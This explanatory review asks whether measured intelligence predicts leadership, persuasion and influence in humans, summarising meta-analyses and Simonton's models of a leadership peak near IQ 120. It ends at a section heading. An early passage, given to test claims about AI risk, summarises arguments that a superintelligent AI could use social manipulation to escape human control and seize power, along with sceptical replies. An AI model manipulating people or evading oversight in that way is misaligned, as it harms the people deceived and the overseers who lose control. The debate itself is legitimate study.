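# Whether general cognitive ability predicts persuasion and social influence in humans

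## What is being measured, and the argument that rests on it

General cognitive ability, or intelligence in the sense that IQ tests estimate, predicts how well people do at school and, less closely, how well they do at work. A separate question is whether it also predicts power over other people: whether those who score higher on mental tests persuade others more often, become leaders more often, rise to more powerful posts and gain more from negotiations. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied these outcomes, usually one at a time. Their results also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence, because some arguments about the dangers of very capable AI systems assume that greater intelligence brings greater power over people. Comparing people of different ability is one way to check that assumption.

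### General cognitive ability and IQ

The idea of a general cognitive ability comes from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, even when the tasks seem unrelated, such as defining words and completing visual patterns. The British psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904 and named the common element *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews later research, including the psychologist John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 studies from the 20th century. Carroll found positive correlations among the tests in every study, and a general component that accounted for about 40% of the differences in people's performance. The remainder reflects narrower abilities such as memory or processing speed, skills specific to a single test, and error. Two quite different sets of tests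 rank people in nearly the same order. The order also lasts, with scores at age 11 correlating between .6 and .7 with scores at about 80. Researchers still don't know why the tests correlate.

An IQ score gives a person's position in a population. Test-makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115 and about 2% score above 130. The scale has no natural zero, so someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

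Standard IQ tests do not measure how well someone wins over an audience or strikes a deal, so any link between test scores and influence is an empirical finding and does not follow from the definition. Deary and colleagues regard *g* as important but add that it is "far from being all that matters".

### What a correlation means for two people

Most of the relevant studies report a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from -1 to 1. Researchers compute it by expressing each person's two scores as standard deviations above or below the average, multiplying them together, and averaging the products over everyone. If people who are above average on one measure are usually above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is *r*. The coefficient is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of one standardized score from the other. If *r* = .20, the prediction is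 that people two standard deviations above the mean in intelligence (an IQ of 130) will average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in influence.

Researchers often square *r* and call the result the variance explained, so that a correlation of .30 "explains only 9%". Funder and Ozer (2019) argue in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* that this distorts the size of an effect, and they illustrate the problem with a borrowed coin game. A player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The nickel's result correlates .45 with the winnings and the dime's .89. Squaring these gives 20% and 80%, which suggests that the dime matters four times as much as the nickel, although it pays only twice as much.

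A more intuitive translation asks about pairs of people. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, derived it for two traits that jointly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Pick two people at random. The probability that the more intelligent of them is also the more influential is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula has a geometrical explanation. Take the difference between the two people in intelligence and the difference in influence; these differences also correlate at *r*. The influence difference can be split into a part that follows intelligence and an independent remainder. Plotted against each other in standard units, the intelligence difference and that remainder form a round cloud of points, equally dense in every direction. The cases in which the same person comes out ahead on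 both traits fill two opposite wedges of the cloud, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Adding the wedges and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Chance that the more intelligent of two people is also the more influential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| .17 | 3% | 55% |
| .27 | 7% | 59% |
| .50 | 25% | 67% |
| .80 | 64% | 80% |
| .95 | 90% | 90% |

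For example, fathers' and sons' heights correlated .40 in data that Karl Pearson published in 1896. Wuensch (2015) calculates in *CL* that, with this correlation, the taller of two fathers has the taller son 63% of the time.

The pair figure describes randomly chosen pairs, who differ by only about 17 IQ points on average. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) shows that the same normal model can handle other cut-offs, which matters for anything as rare as great power. If *r* is again .20, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 2.5% chance of being in the top 1% for influence, nearly three times the 0.9% chance for a person with an IQ of 100. Almost everyone with an IQ of 130 is still outside the top 1%.

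Whether a correlation of .20 counts as weak depends on the comparison. Funder and Ozer list some familiar effects. Height and weight correlate .44 among American adults, and the effect of drugs such as ibuprofen on pain is equivalent to .14. The tendency of more credible speakers to be more persuasive comes to .10. The average across 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology was .19. They also point out that an effect too small to notice in a single event can matter over many. A slight edge in persuasion could add up over a career, even though it would hardly show in one conversation.

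A correlation between intelligence and influence measures only how well a straight line fits the data, so a relation that rises to a peak and then falls can produce an *r* near zero. A correlation also does not show that intelligence causes influence. Prosperous parents, for instance, may give a child both better schooling and useful acquaintances.

### Corrections, and job performance as a yardstick

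Published correlations may be raw or corrected, and the two can differ a lot. One correction is for measurement error. A supervisor's rating of an employee partly reflects the supervisor's tastes, and this noise weakens the correlation. To correct for it, researchers divide the observed *r* by the square root of the rating's reliability, which they estimate from how closely two raters agree. With a reliability of .60, an observed .16 becomes .21. Raters agree less about managers than about other employees (.46 against .61, in figures that Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cite), so the same .16 would become .24 for managers. Some researchers also correct for error in the intelligence test, which raises the figure further.

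The other correction deals with range restriction. A business school that admits only high scorers, or a firm that hires only them, yields a sample whose members differ little in ability, and ability then has less room to predict anything. Where people entered the sample on their test scores alone, the corrected value is

*Ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

where *U* is the standard deviation in the wider population divided by that in the sample. If the sample has two thirds of the population's spread, an observed .20 rises to .29. Selection in real life usually rests on several things at once, including unrecorded impressions from interviews, and the right correction is then harder to know.

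The estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance depends heavily on how it is corrected. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the corrected correlation with overall job performance at .51, and most of their field accepted that figure for two decades. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the corrections in 2022 and got .31. They explained the following year that the large adjustments for range restriction came from studies that had tested applicants before hiring. Earlier reviewers had applied those adjustments to all studies, although about 80% of studies tested people already in the job, whom employers had seldom chosen by the test in question. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), Sackett's group pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people in total. The observed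 correlation was .16 and the corrected one .22. A correlation of .51 implies that the more intelligent of two workers is the better performer 67% of the time, while .22 implies 57%. The corrected correlation also varied between settings, with a standard deviation of .11, so roughly the middle 80% of settings would lie between .08 and .36.

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, dispute the lower numbers, arguing that Sackett's group assumed away range restriction that it could have measured. Most of the older data come from a United States Employment Service test battery. Its manual reports the spread of scores in each sample, and Hunter based the original corrections on those figures. Ones and Viswesvaran also criticise an early version of the newer analysis for making no range correction for 82 of its 114 studies. Their complaint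 has merit, since a narrow spread of scores weakens a correlation whatever caused the narrowness. The dispute concerns only how far the true figure lies above the observed .16, and it is a reason not to compare raw correlations with corrected ones.

The two camps also disagree about why the newer studies give lower figures. Sackett and colleagues suggest that manufacturing jobs have declined and teamwork has grown, so performance ratings now depend more on how people behave toward one another, where ability may matter less. Ones and Viswesvaran reply that work has become more complex, which should make ability matter more. No one has tested either explanation directly. If the first is right, we would expect ability to correlate modestly with influence as well.

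### Four meanings of influence

"Influence" covers at least four outcomes, and researchers measure them in different ways.

The narrowest form of influence is changing someone's mind. Experimenters measure it by asking people what they believe before and after they hear an argument. In a shop, the equivalent is a sale. The result depends as much on the listener, including how firmly they held their original view, as on the speaker.

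People choose a leader by voting or by rating the members of their group. They are influenced by how intelligent a person seems, since they can't see test results, and by how much the person talks, how confident the person appears and whatever else they like. Leading well once chosen is a separate outcome, which researchers assess from ratings or from the group's results.

People usually reach a powerful post after many such choices, made over decades by parties, voters, boards and patrons. They also have to want the post, and many able people do not. Much of the power belongs to the office and passes to the next holder, regardless of which holder is more persuasive.

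Gaining from a bargain is the easiest of the four to measure, because the outcome is money or points. In distributive bargaining, the parties divide a fixed amount, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In integrative bargaining, both can do better if they discover that they care about different things. A clever negotiator may therefore leave the other side richer as well, and it is debatable whether that counts as power over anyone.

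A person can have some of the four without the others. A head of government may fail to shift public opinion on a single issue, and a gifted advocate may never hold office. The studies also differ in whether they measure people at full effort or in their typical behavior. A negotiation exercise lasts perhaps an hour, with everyone trying, whereas a political career reflects what someone does on ordinary days for thirty years. Sackett and colleagues expect cognitive ability to predict performance at full effort better than typical performance. If that also holds for influence, short experiments would show a closer link with intelligence than careers do.

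### The claim and the sceptical reply

Several writers on AI risk hold that greater intelligence brings power over people. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, says an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and encourage the actions it wants. The summary adds that a system good at AI research might build social skills it lacked. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to the objection that nerds do not run the world. They agree that nerds do not, but by intelligence they mean whatever separates humans from mice, which includes charisma because it is a product of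 the brain, like engineering skill. On this view, swaying a crowd and reaching the moon both depend on intelligence, so a machine that far exceeded humans in every part of it would also be better at persuading people.

Sceptics reply that the most intelligent people do not hold the most power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people do not have the most of it: "The physicists are not running the world." Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing...*, note that Swedish politicians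 and company heads score lower on average than Swedish doctors in army cognitive tests. They doubt that superior intelligence would help much with social manipulation, and give the example of an adult trying to talk a child out of a toy. The sceptics conclude that if intelligence adds so little to people's influence, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person without being correspondingly more powerful.

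## Who becomes the leader of a group

The sceptics' examples come from the top of politics, business and the professions, where careers take decades and luck plays a large part. Small groups allow a simpler comparison. A researcher can give a few people a joint problem, or visit a platoon or an office, and check whether the members who score higher on an intelligence test are the ones the others treat as leaders.

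In the meta-analysis *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004), the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies averaged the results from 151 samples with a total of 40,652 people. The average observed correlation between intelligence and leadership was .17. It rose to .21 after correction for measurement error and to .27 after a further correction for range restriction. At a correlation of .27, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would rank higher on leadership 59% of the time.

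### How the 2004 estimate works

Judge, Colbert and Ilies included in their analysis only studies that provided a correlation between a measure of intelligence and a measure of leadership. They grouped the samples by how each study had measured the two. Intelligence was measured either by a test or by other people's impressions. According to the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), nearly 95% of the studies used written measures such as standardized tests. Leadership was measured as either emergence (being chosen or seen as the leader) or effectiveness (leading well).

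The average sample had about 270 people. In a sample that size, chance typically moves a correlation about .06 away from its true value, so two studies that report .10 and .24 may be measuring the same true correlation. Averaging across studies removes most of this noise. The corrections then raise the average. The step from .21 to .27 corresponds, by the range restriction formula given earlier, to samples with about three quarters of the population's spread in intelligence.

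Colleagues in an office have usually had similar schooling and passed similar hiring screens, so .21 is the better estimate of how well cognitive ability predicts which of them will lead. The .27 applies to people drawn from the whole population, who rarely form a single group. Both figures are close to the .22 that Sackett and colleagues found for job performance, although the corrections differ.

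The .27 correlation is an average over very different settings, and Judge, Colbert and Ilies give an 80% credibility interval of .05 to .48 around it. This interval estimates how much the true correlation varies from one setting to another, after subtracting the scatter that chance would produce. A confidence interval would instead show how precisely researchers know the average. A tenth of settings should fall below .05 and a tenth above .48. If the true correlations follow a normal distribution, about one setting in twenty has a correlation below zero, meaning that more intelligent members are slightly less likely to lead.

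### Why the 1986 estimate was .50

Before 2004 the best-known figure was much higher. It came from a 1986 paper by Robert Lord, Christy De Vader and George Alliger that did much to revive research on leaders' traits. Leadership researchers had largely given up on traits after reviews by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959 reported that no trait consistently separated leaders from other people across situations. Lord, De Vader and Alliger argued that later writers had misread both reviews. Mann had looked at who attained leadership status, as judged by peers, observers or a formal nomination, but many theorists cited him on how well leaders perform, probably because his title contains the phrase "Personality and Performance in Small Groups".

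Lord, De Vader and Alliger conducted a meta-analysis of this older literature and found that intelligence, dominance and masculinity-femininity were all significantly related to being seen as a leader. Their estimate for intelligence was .50. They also concluded that most of the variation between studies came from differences in method, leaving little need for theories in which each situation calls for its own kind of leader.

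The estimate was based on only 18 correlations. Some of the studies used school grades instead of test scores, and grades also reflect diligence, good behavior and a teacher's opinion, any of which might help a student to lead. Others used classmates' or observers' impressions of how intelligent someone was. These impressions correlate with leadership far more strongly than test scores do, for reasons that may have little to do with ability.

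That mixture probably does not account for the whole gap. In the 2004 data, leader emergence correlates .19 with tested intelligence and .60 with perceived intelligence. Averaging the two gives .50 only if perceived intelligence gets about three quarters of the weight. The grades and the small number of correlations presumably also contributed. However much each contributed, the later figures are a much better guide to what a test score predicts.

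### Being intelligent and seeming intelligent

The breakdown by type of measure is more informative than the overall average.

| Measure of intelligence | Measure of leadership | Correlation | Chance that the higher of two people on the first is also higher on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Emergence | .19 | 56% |
| Tested | Effectiveness, by ratings | .15 | 55% |
| Tested | Effectiveness, by the group's results | .25 | 58% |
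| Perceived | Emergence | .60 | 70% |

A correlation of .19 between intelligence and leadership still gives the most intelligent member of a group some advantage. If both traits are normally distributed, the most intelligent of eight people would become the leader about 19% of the time, compared with 12.5% if intelligence made no difference. The leader's IQ would average about four points above the population mean.

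The figure of .60 for perceived intelligence looks like evidence that seeming clever greatly helps a person become a leader. Implicit leadership theory, which Lord helped to develop, predicts this. It holds that people compare the members of their group with a mental picture of a typical leader and accept whoever fits best as leader. Most people's picture includes intelligence, so a member who speaks fluently and confidently might gain followers whether or not their suggestions are any good.

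Group members may also infer that someone is intelligent because they have seen that person take charge. A third possibility is that neither judgment causes the other. In many of these studies the same people rate both intelligence and leadership, and they will rate someone they like or admire highly on both. All three explanations would produce a large correlation, so .60 is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of seeming intelligent.

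Rubin, Bartels and Bommer (2002), in *Are leaders smarter or do they just seem that way?*, hypothesized that intelligence helps people emerge as leaders by making them appear intellectually competent to the group. They observed 347 business undergraduates in an academic assessment center, where students work through exercises while others evaluate them. Their model of this process fitted the data well, but that is weak evidence that appearing competent leads to leadership, because a model in which leadership creates the impression of competence may fit the same correlations equally well. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to collect impressions of intelligence before anyone had begun to lead, preferably from observers who did not also rate leadership.

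If intelligence affects emergence only through the impression it makes, the correlation between test scores and emergence (.19) equals the correlation between test scores and impressions multiplied by the correlation between impressions and emergence (.60). The correlation between test scores and impressions would then have to be .32, so groups would need only a rough idea of who is intelligent for impressions to explain the entire effect. That correlation would have to be higher if part of the .60 comes from reverse inference or general liking.

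In a review, Paunova distinguishes two ways people come to lead task groups. Some achieve leadership through behavior that helps the group, while others have it ascribed to them because they have characteristics the group associates with leaders. Intelligence could help in both ways, since an able member may solve the problem in front of everyone or may simply have the vocabulary and degree that people expect of a leader. The distinction matters for judging how much power intelligence brings, because only achieved leadership depends on having the ability, and anyone who can give the right impression can have leadership ascribed to them.

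### Ratings of leaders and the results of their groups

Among leaders, intelligence test scores correlate .15 with other people's ratings of their effectiveness and .25 with their group's actual results. The correlation with ratings may be lower because raters give too little credit for good decisions whose benefits are hard to see, and too much for manner. It would also be lower if ratings rose with intelligence only up to a point, and one study of managers found that ratings peak near an IQ of 120.

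*Great man or great myth?* (Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern in a larger comparison, which combined 187 studies of leader effectiveness and examined 25 characteristics. Most characteristics, including dominance, self-confidence, charisma and interpersonal skills, correlated more closely with ratings of effectiveness than with objective measures, with average correlations of .29 and .21. Cognitive ability, energy, flexibility, and skill in organizing and planning correlated more closely with objective measures. The two meta-analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sets of studies would be. Still, it suggests that confidence and charisma improve people's impressions of a leader somewhat more than they improve the group's results, and that the reverse is true of intelligence.

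Intelligence was not among the strongest predictors of effectiveness in Hoffman's comparison. Charisma had a corrected correlation of .57, decision making .52, management skills .40, problem-solving skills .39 and dominance .35. The figure for charisma needs the same caution as the one for perceived intelligence, since people who think a leader is effective are likely to call that leader charismatic. Decision making and problem solving are even harder to compare with intelligence, because both presumably draw on it. Hoffman and colleagues expected skills like these to predict effectiveness better than lasting traits, which they thought affected it less directly. On average the two predicted it about equally well, at .26 for skills and knowledge and .27 for traits.

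The relation between intelligence and effectiveness did not depend on how senior the leaders were, but it was stronger in businesses than in government and military organizations. Hoffman and colleagues had thought seniority might matter because senior leaders have survived several rounds of selection, and so vary less, and because events beyond their control affect their results more. Self-confidence, charisma and past experience did correlate less with effectiveness among more senior leaders.

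Leaders' behavior predicts their effectiveness better than their traits do. In *Trait and behavioral theories of leadership*, DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) found that traits and behaviors together explained at least 31% of the variance in effectiveness, and that behaviors generally explained more of it. Their analysis favored a model in which traits influence effectiveness through behavior. On that model, a leader's intelligence benefits a group only to the extent that the leader uses it to do something helpful, such as making a clear plan.

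### Stress and directiveness

In the 1980s, the psychologist Fred Fiedler built a theory around this last point. In his cognitive resource theory, the leader thinks of a good plan and tells the group what to do, and the group carries it out. Stress can disrupt the planning, because a leader who is worried, especially about a hostile superior, has less attention for the problem. And if the leader seldom gives directions, the group never receives the plan. In either case, the theory predicts that the leader's intelligence will hardly affect the outcome.

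Judge, Colbert and Ilies found correlations that match both predictions. Intelligence correlated .32 with leadership when the leader was under little stress, but the correlation was effectively zero (-.04) under high stress. The correlation was .27 for leaders who told the group what to do and effectively zero (-.08) for those who did not.

These contrasts are the largest in the analysis apart from the one between tested and perceived intelligence, but they come from a small number of studies, because few researchers recorded how stressed or how directive their leaders were. With so few samples, a single unusual one could move the average a long way. Comparing studies also cannot isolate the cause, since the studies of leaders under high stress may have drawn on different organizations, used different tests or measured leadership differently. A stronger test would randomly assign leaders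 to calm or stressful conditions, and to giving orders or only chairing a discussion.

If the contrasts are real, they help explain why the credibility interval is wide, since the pool mixes settings in which leaders could use their intelligence with settings in which they could not. In that case, an average near .20 or .27 may understate the effect of intelligence in a calm group with a leader who gives instructions, and overstate it in a crisis.

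Published and unpublished studies also gave different results, which may reflect selective publication. Journals prefer clear findings, and researchers who find no relation between intelligence and leadership may not publish the result. An average of only published studies could therefore be too high. Including unpublished studies reduces this problem but does not remove it, because some cannot be found.

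### Personality as a rival predictor

Two years before the work on intelligence, Judge, Ilies and two other colleagues did a similar meta-analysis of personality, using the "Big Five", a standard set of broad traits. Leadership correlated .31 with extraversion (being sociable, assertive and energetic), .28 with conscientiousness (being organized and persistent), .24 with openness (curiosity and imagination), -.24 with neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) and .08 with agreeableness (warmth and trust).

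These figures are corrected for measurement error but not for range restriction, so the comparable value for intelligence is .21. Extraversion therefore predicts leadership better than intelligence does, by a moderate margin. The more extraverted of two people ranks higher on leadership 60% of the time, and the more intelligent one does so 57% of the time. The gap is wider for leadership emergence alone, where the correlation is .33 for extraversion and .19 for tested intelligence. According to the University of Florida, Judge cited Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan as leaders with very different styles whose charisma came partly from extraversion.

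Extraversion also predicts who takes the lead when strangers meet without an appointed leader. In a leaderless group discussion, a method employers have used for more than sixty years, observers give several people a topic or problem and note who leads. *Who emerges as a leader?* (Ensari, Riggio and colleagues, 2011) combined 45 studies of such discussions. The most notable predictors were extraversion and an authoritarian personality, roughly a strong belief in hierarchy and obedience. Authoritarian people may emerge as leaders because they are more willing to tell strangers what to do, rather than because they have better ideas.

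The traits that help someone become a leader differ from those that help them be judged a good one. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* describes emergence as a matter of getting ahead of others, which favors assertive traits such as extraversion. Effectiveness includes both directing the group toward its goals and keeping it satisfied. Consistent with this account, agreeableness in the 2002 figures had almost no correlation with emergence (.05) but a clear one with effectiveness (.21).

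In 2024, Javalagi and colleagues extended the personality work with a far larger international pool of 120 samples for emergence and 116 for effectiveness. Personality, especially extraversion and agreeableness, predicted effectiveness better in societies that value interdependence. Honesty and humility also predicted effectiveness after controlling for the Big Five. If culture changes how much personality matters, it may also change how much intelligence matters, so an average drawn largely from American students, soldiers and managers may not hold elsewhere.

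Comparing ability with personality across meta-analyses is imprecise because each pools different people. One part of *Being Smart Is Not Enough* avoids this problem by measuring both in the same leaders. Cognitive ability correlated .24 with supervisors' ratings of leadership performance, accounting for about 6% of the variance, and .22 with income. Its correlation of .14 with level of leadership was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Adding the Big Five personality traits raised the explained variance by 15 percentage points for rated performance, 9 for income and 8 for level. This comparison favors personality, since five scores can fit the data by chance more easily than one. Contrary to the meta-analysis, people with greater emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) held somewhat lower positions.

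Other traits matter because they affect the impression a person makes. People high in self-monitoring read social cues and adjust their behavior to suit the people around them. *Do Chameleons Lead Better?* (Lei, Wang and Pinto, 2023) pooled 55 samples and found that such people were more likely to emerge as leaders and to be rated effective. When the ratings came from subordinates, however, the relations were typically not significant. Subordinates see a leader every day, often with no one more important present, so they may be less impressed by a skilled performance.

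*The Beauty Bias and Leader Emergence* (2025), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Management*, examines the role of physical attractiveness. For intelligence, the 2004 estimates have held up reasonably well. A later review of research on gifted children, *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, puts the correlation at around .20 and describes it as fairly stable across studies. It also cites a long-term study in which people who had scored higher as children were more likely to hold leadership roles at various points in adulthood. Because they took the test decades before holding these roles, their success as leaders cannot have raised their scores.

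### Speaking time

The person who talks most in a group usually becomes its leader. The strongest version of this idea, called the babble hypothesis, holds that who becomes leader depends only on how much each person talks, not on the quality of what they say.

It is harder to show that talking causes leadership than that the two are correlated. Group members may direct questions to someone they already see as the leader, who then talks more in order to answer. Intelligent or extraverted people may also talk more but attract support for reasons other than their talking. Earlier experiments varied how much people talked, but often placed artificial limits on how they could communicate. More natural studies did not always control for participants' traits or their roles in the task.

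MacLaren and colleagues tried to answer both objections in *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020). They observed 256 students in 33 groups as they planned and played a computer simulation of a military or business problem. Afterwards the members nominated leaders, and the researchers compared the nominations with how long each person had spoken. Speaking time still had a direct effect after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender and the possibility that other causes determined how long people spoke. Ohio State University's *Speaking Time and Leadership* adds that speaking time was far more strongly linked to emerging as a leader than cognitive ability or personality test results were. Men also received higher leadership ratings than women, even after the researchers accounted for men speaking more.

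The result does not establish the strong form of the babble hypothesis, because controlling for intelligence does not control for the quality of what people said. A test score measures a person's ability, not whether a particular remark was sensible. Controlling for speaking time could also hide part of the effect of intelligence, if intelligent people talk more because they have more to contribute. But the correlation between tested intelligence and leader emergence is low even before any such adjustment, so this indirect effect is likely small.

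Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, in *Signaling with babble?*, treat speaking time as a signal from which group members infer who is fit to lead. They ask whether members accurately notice how much each person talks, how the effect of speaking time changes during a discussion, and whether listeners respond differently to men and women. The first question is important for the whole account because a signal can only work if people notice it.

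Members of student groups that meet only once know almost nothing about one another, and the task ends before anyone can build a record of being right. How much each person talks is therefore one of the few things they can go by when choosing a leader. Colleagues who work together for years can see whose advice turned out well, so they may give more weight to good judgment and less to how much someone talks.

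## Whether ratings of leaders peak near an IQ of 120

The correlations between intelligence and leadership measure how closely the two follow a straight line, on which a rise in IQ from 130 to 140 helps a leader exactly as much as a rise from 100 to 110. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that the higher rise doesn't help as much, because people may be reluctant to follow someone whose ideas they can't understand. If he was right, the low average correlations could hide a large benefit of intelligence in the lower part of the range and a penalty at the top. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested the theory on managers at multinational companies. Colleagues' ratings of the managers rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

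### Simonton's four models

Simonton developed the theory as a series of four models, each adding something the previous one leaves out. His *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his papers, gives the IQ at which each model predicts the most influence.

The superiority model considers only the ability to solve problems. It assumes that people accept guidance from those who are better at this than they are, so a person's influence depends on the share of the group that is less intelligent. If the group's scores are normally distributed, that share is Φ(*z*), where *z* is the person's distance above the group's average in standard deviations and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Someone at the average is more intelligent than 50% of the group, compared with 84% for someone one standard deviation above it and 98% for someone two above. In this model, extra intelligence never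 reduces influence, but it adds little beyond an IQ of about 120 because few people in the group are more intelligent than that.

In the comprehension model, followers also have to understand their leader. A very intelligent person may propose solutions that others can't follow, speak in a complicated way, and seem too cerebral to be one of the group. Simonton assumed that people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than they are, or 16 points on the IQ scale he used. Influence then depends on the share of the group, Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1), that is less intelligent than the speaker but within that distance. The share is largest, at 38%, for someone half a standard deviation above the average, with an IQ of 108.

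This model only works if intelligent people do not simplify what they say. Antonakis and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that simplifying may seem condescending to less intelligent listeners and unsophisticated to more intelligent ones. They accept that comprehension would no longer matter if a leader could simplify without giving either impression. Good teachers seem to do this routinely, so the predicted penalty may fall mainly on very intelligent people who explain things badly.

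The criticism model takes account of rivals. People who are more intelligent than the leader can find fault with the leader's ideas, so Simonton subtracted their share of the group, 1 − Φ(*z*), from the share that can follow:

influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)]

To find the maximum, imagine that the person becomes slightly more intelligent. They overtake a few people just above them, in proportion to φ(*z*), the height of the normal curve at that point. Each of these people counts twice, because the leader loses a critic and gains a potential follower. At the same time the leader loses touch with a few people one standard deviation below, in proportion to φ(*z* − 1). Influence stops rising when the loss equals the gain:

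φ(*z* − 1) = 2φ(*z*)

The height of the normal curve is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), so the ratio φ(*z* − 1)/φ(*z*) simplifies to e^(*z* − 1/2). Setting the ratio equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*z* = 1/2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

This is an IQ of 119 on Simonton's scale and 118 on the usual scale, which has a standard deviation of 15. The table uses the usual scale to show how the parts combine in a group with an average IQ of 100.

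| IQ | Less intelligent than the leader | Of these, able to follow | More intelligent than the leader | Net influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 108 | 70% | 38% | 30% | 9 |
| 115 | 84% | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 118 | 88% | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 130 | 98% | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 145 | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

The theory predicts a broad peak, with anyone with an IQ between 115 and 122 having nearly the maximum influence. A person with an IQ of 130 would have less influence than one at 118 but more than one at 108, and even someone at 145 would have more influence than the average group member.

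The position of the peak depends little on how far above their own level people can understand someone. If that limit is *c* standard deviations, the peak is at *c*/2 + (ln 2)/*c* standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the limit from one to two moves the peak only from 1.19 to 1.35. The limit has a larger effect on how much influence people above the peak lose. A person with an IQ of 130 would have 59% of the maximum influence if the limit were one standard deviation, and 80% if it were two.

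The last model, intellectual stratification, allows groups to differ in average intelligence. Simonton predicts that the most influential member will be between 8 and 20 IQ points above the group's average. The gap should be smaller where members mainly want emotional support and good relations, and larger where they mainly want to get a task done. If the two matter equally, the predicted gap is about 18 points, so the most influential member would have an IQ of 103 in a group that averages 85, 118 in a group that averages 100, and 133 in a group that averages 115. Someone with an IQ of 133 would be ideal for the last group but too intelligent to have the most influence in the second. On this model, a peak at 120 in any one set of data would reflect the average intelligence of the groups studied, not a general limit on the usefulness of intelligence.

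The peak also depends on the spread of intelligence within the group. If comprehension still reaches 15 points and members' scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the peak is 7.5 + *s*²(ln 2)/15 points above the average. This comes to 18 points if *s* is 15, as in the general population, and 14 if *s* is 12, which is more realistic for colleagues who passed the same hiring screens.

### The test on managers

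Over six years, Antonakis and colleagues collected ratings of 379 middle managers, 351 of them from seven multinational companies and the rest from executive courses. The managers worked in 30 countries, more than a third of them in Switzerland. Only 171 had complete data, because it was not always practical to give the intelligence test. Human resources departments, not the managers themselves, chose the potential raters. They supplied about 12 representative names for each manager, mostly subordinates, with a few peers and the manager's boss. An average of 7.7 raters per manager took part, anonymously.

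The managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, a 12-minute intelligence test. One Wonderlic point is worth about two IQ points, and the managers' average score of 25.3 corresponds to an IQ of about 111. Raters rated the managers on 13 styles of leadership. People expect ten of these from a good leader. Five are forms of transformational leadership, such as inspiring people and attending to them as individuals, and four are forms of instrumental leadership, such as setting a strategy and helping people reach their goals. The tenth is rewarding people for good work. The other three are marks of a poor leader, such as stepping in only after something has gone wrong or avoiding decisions.

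Because no one tested the subordinates, Antonakis and colleagues assumed that their average IQ was 106, the test publisher's figure for clerks and general office workers. They added 18 points to predict that ratings of leaders would peak at an IQ of 124.

To look for the peak, they fitted a parabola, with the rating depending on IQ and on the square of IQ:

rating = *b*₁ × IQ + *b*₂ × IQ² + other influences

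If *b*₂ is negative, the curve bends downward and peaks at −*b*₁/(2*b*₂). The other influences were gender, age, the Big Five personality traits, and the manager's company, country and year. The researchers also corrected for measurement error in the test and the ratings.

The curve bent downward for eight of the ten effective styles, although one of the eight passed only a lenient test of significance. The peaks ranged from an IQ of 117 to 122 and averaged 120. Ratings of the managers' overall effectiveness, and of the raters' satisfaction with them, peaked at about 119. After personality and the other individual traits were accounted for, a straight-line relationship with IQ explained only another 0.5% of the differences in ratings, on average, so a study of these managers that fitted only straight lines would have found that intelligence hardly mattered. Adding a squared term, which allows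 for a curve, explained a further 3.4%.

Antonakis and colleagues also expected the managers with very low and very high scores to receive higher ratings for the three ineffective styles, but they found no such pattern. The most intelligent managers' colleagues saw them as doing fewer of the things that good leaders do, but not as more absent or passive.

The observed peak of 120 is within sampling error of the predicted 124. To explain the difference, the researchers suggest that they may have overestimated the subordinates' average, or that these managers' jobs depended more on good relations than they had assumed. Less varied teams would explain it just as well, since a spread of 12 points in a team that averages 106 also gives a peak of 120. The theory allows a leader-follower gap of anywhere from 8 to 20 points, so it would have fit any peak from 114 to 126, and its agreement with the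 data is less impressive than it first appears.

### How steeply the ratings fall

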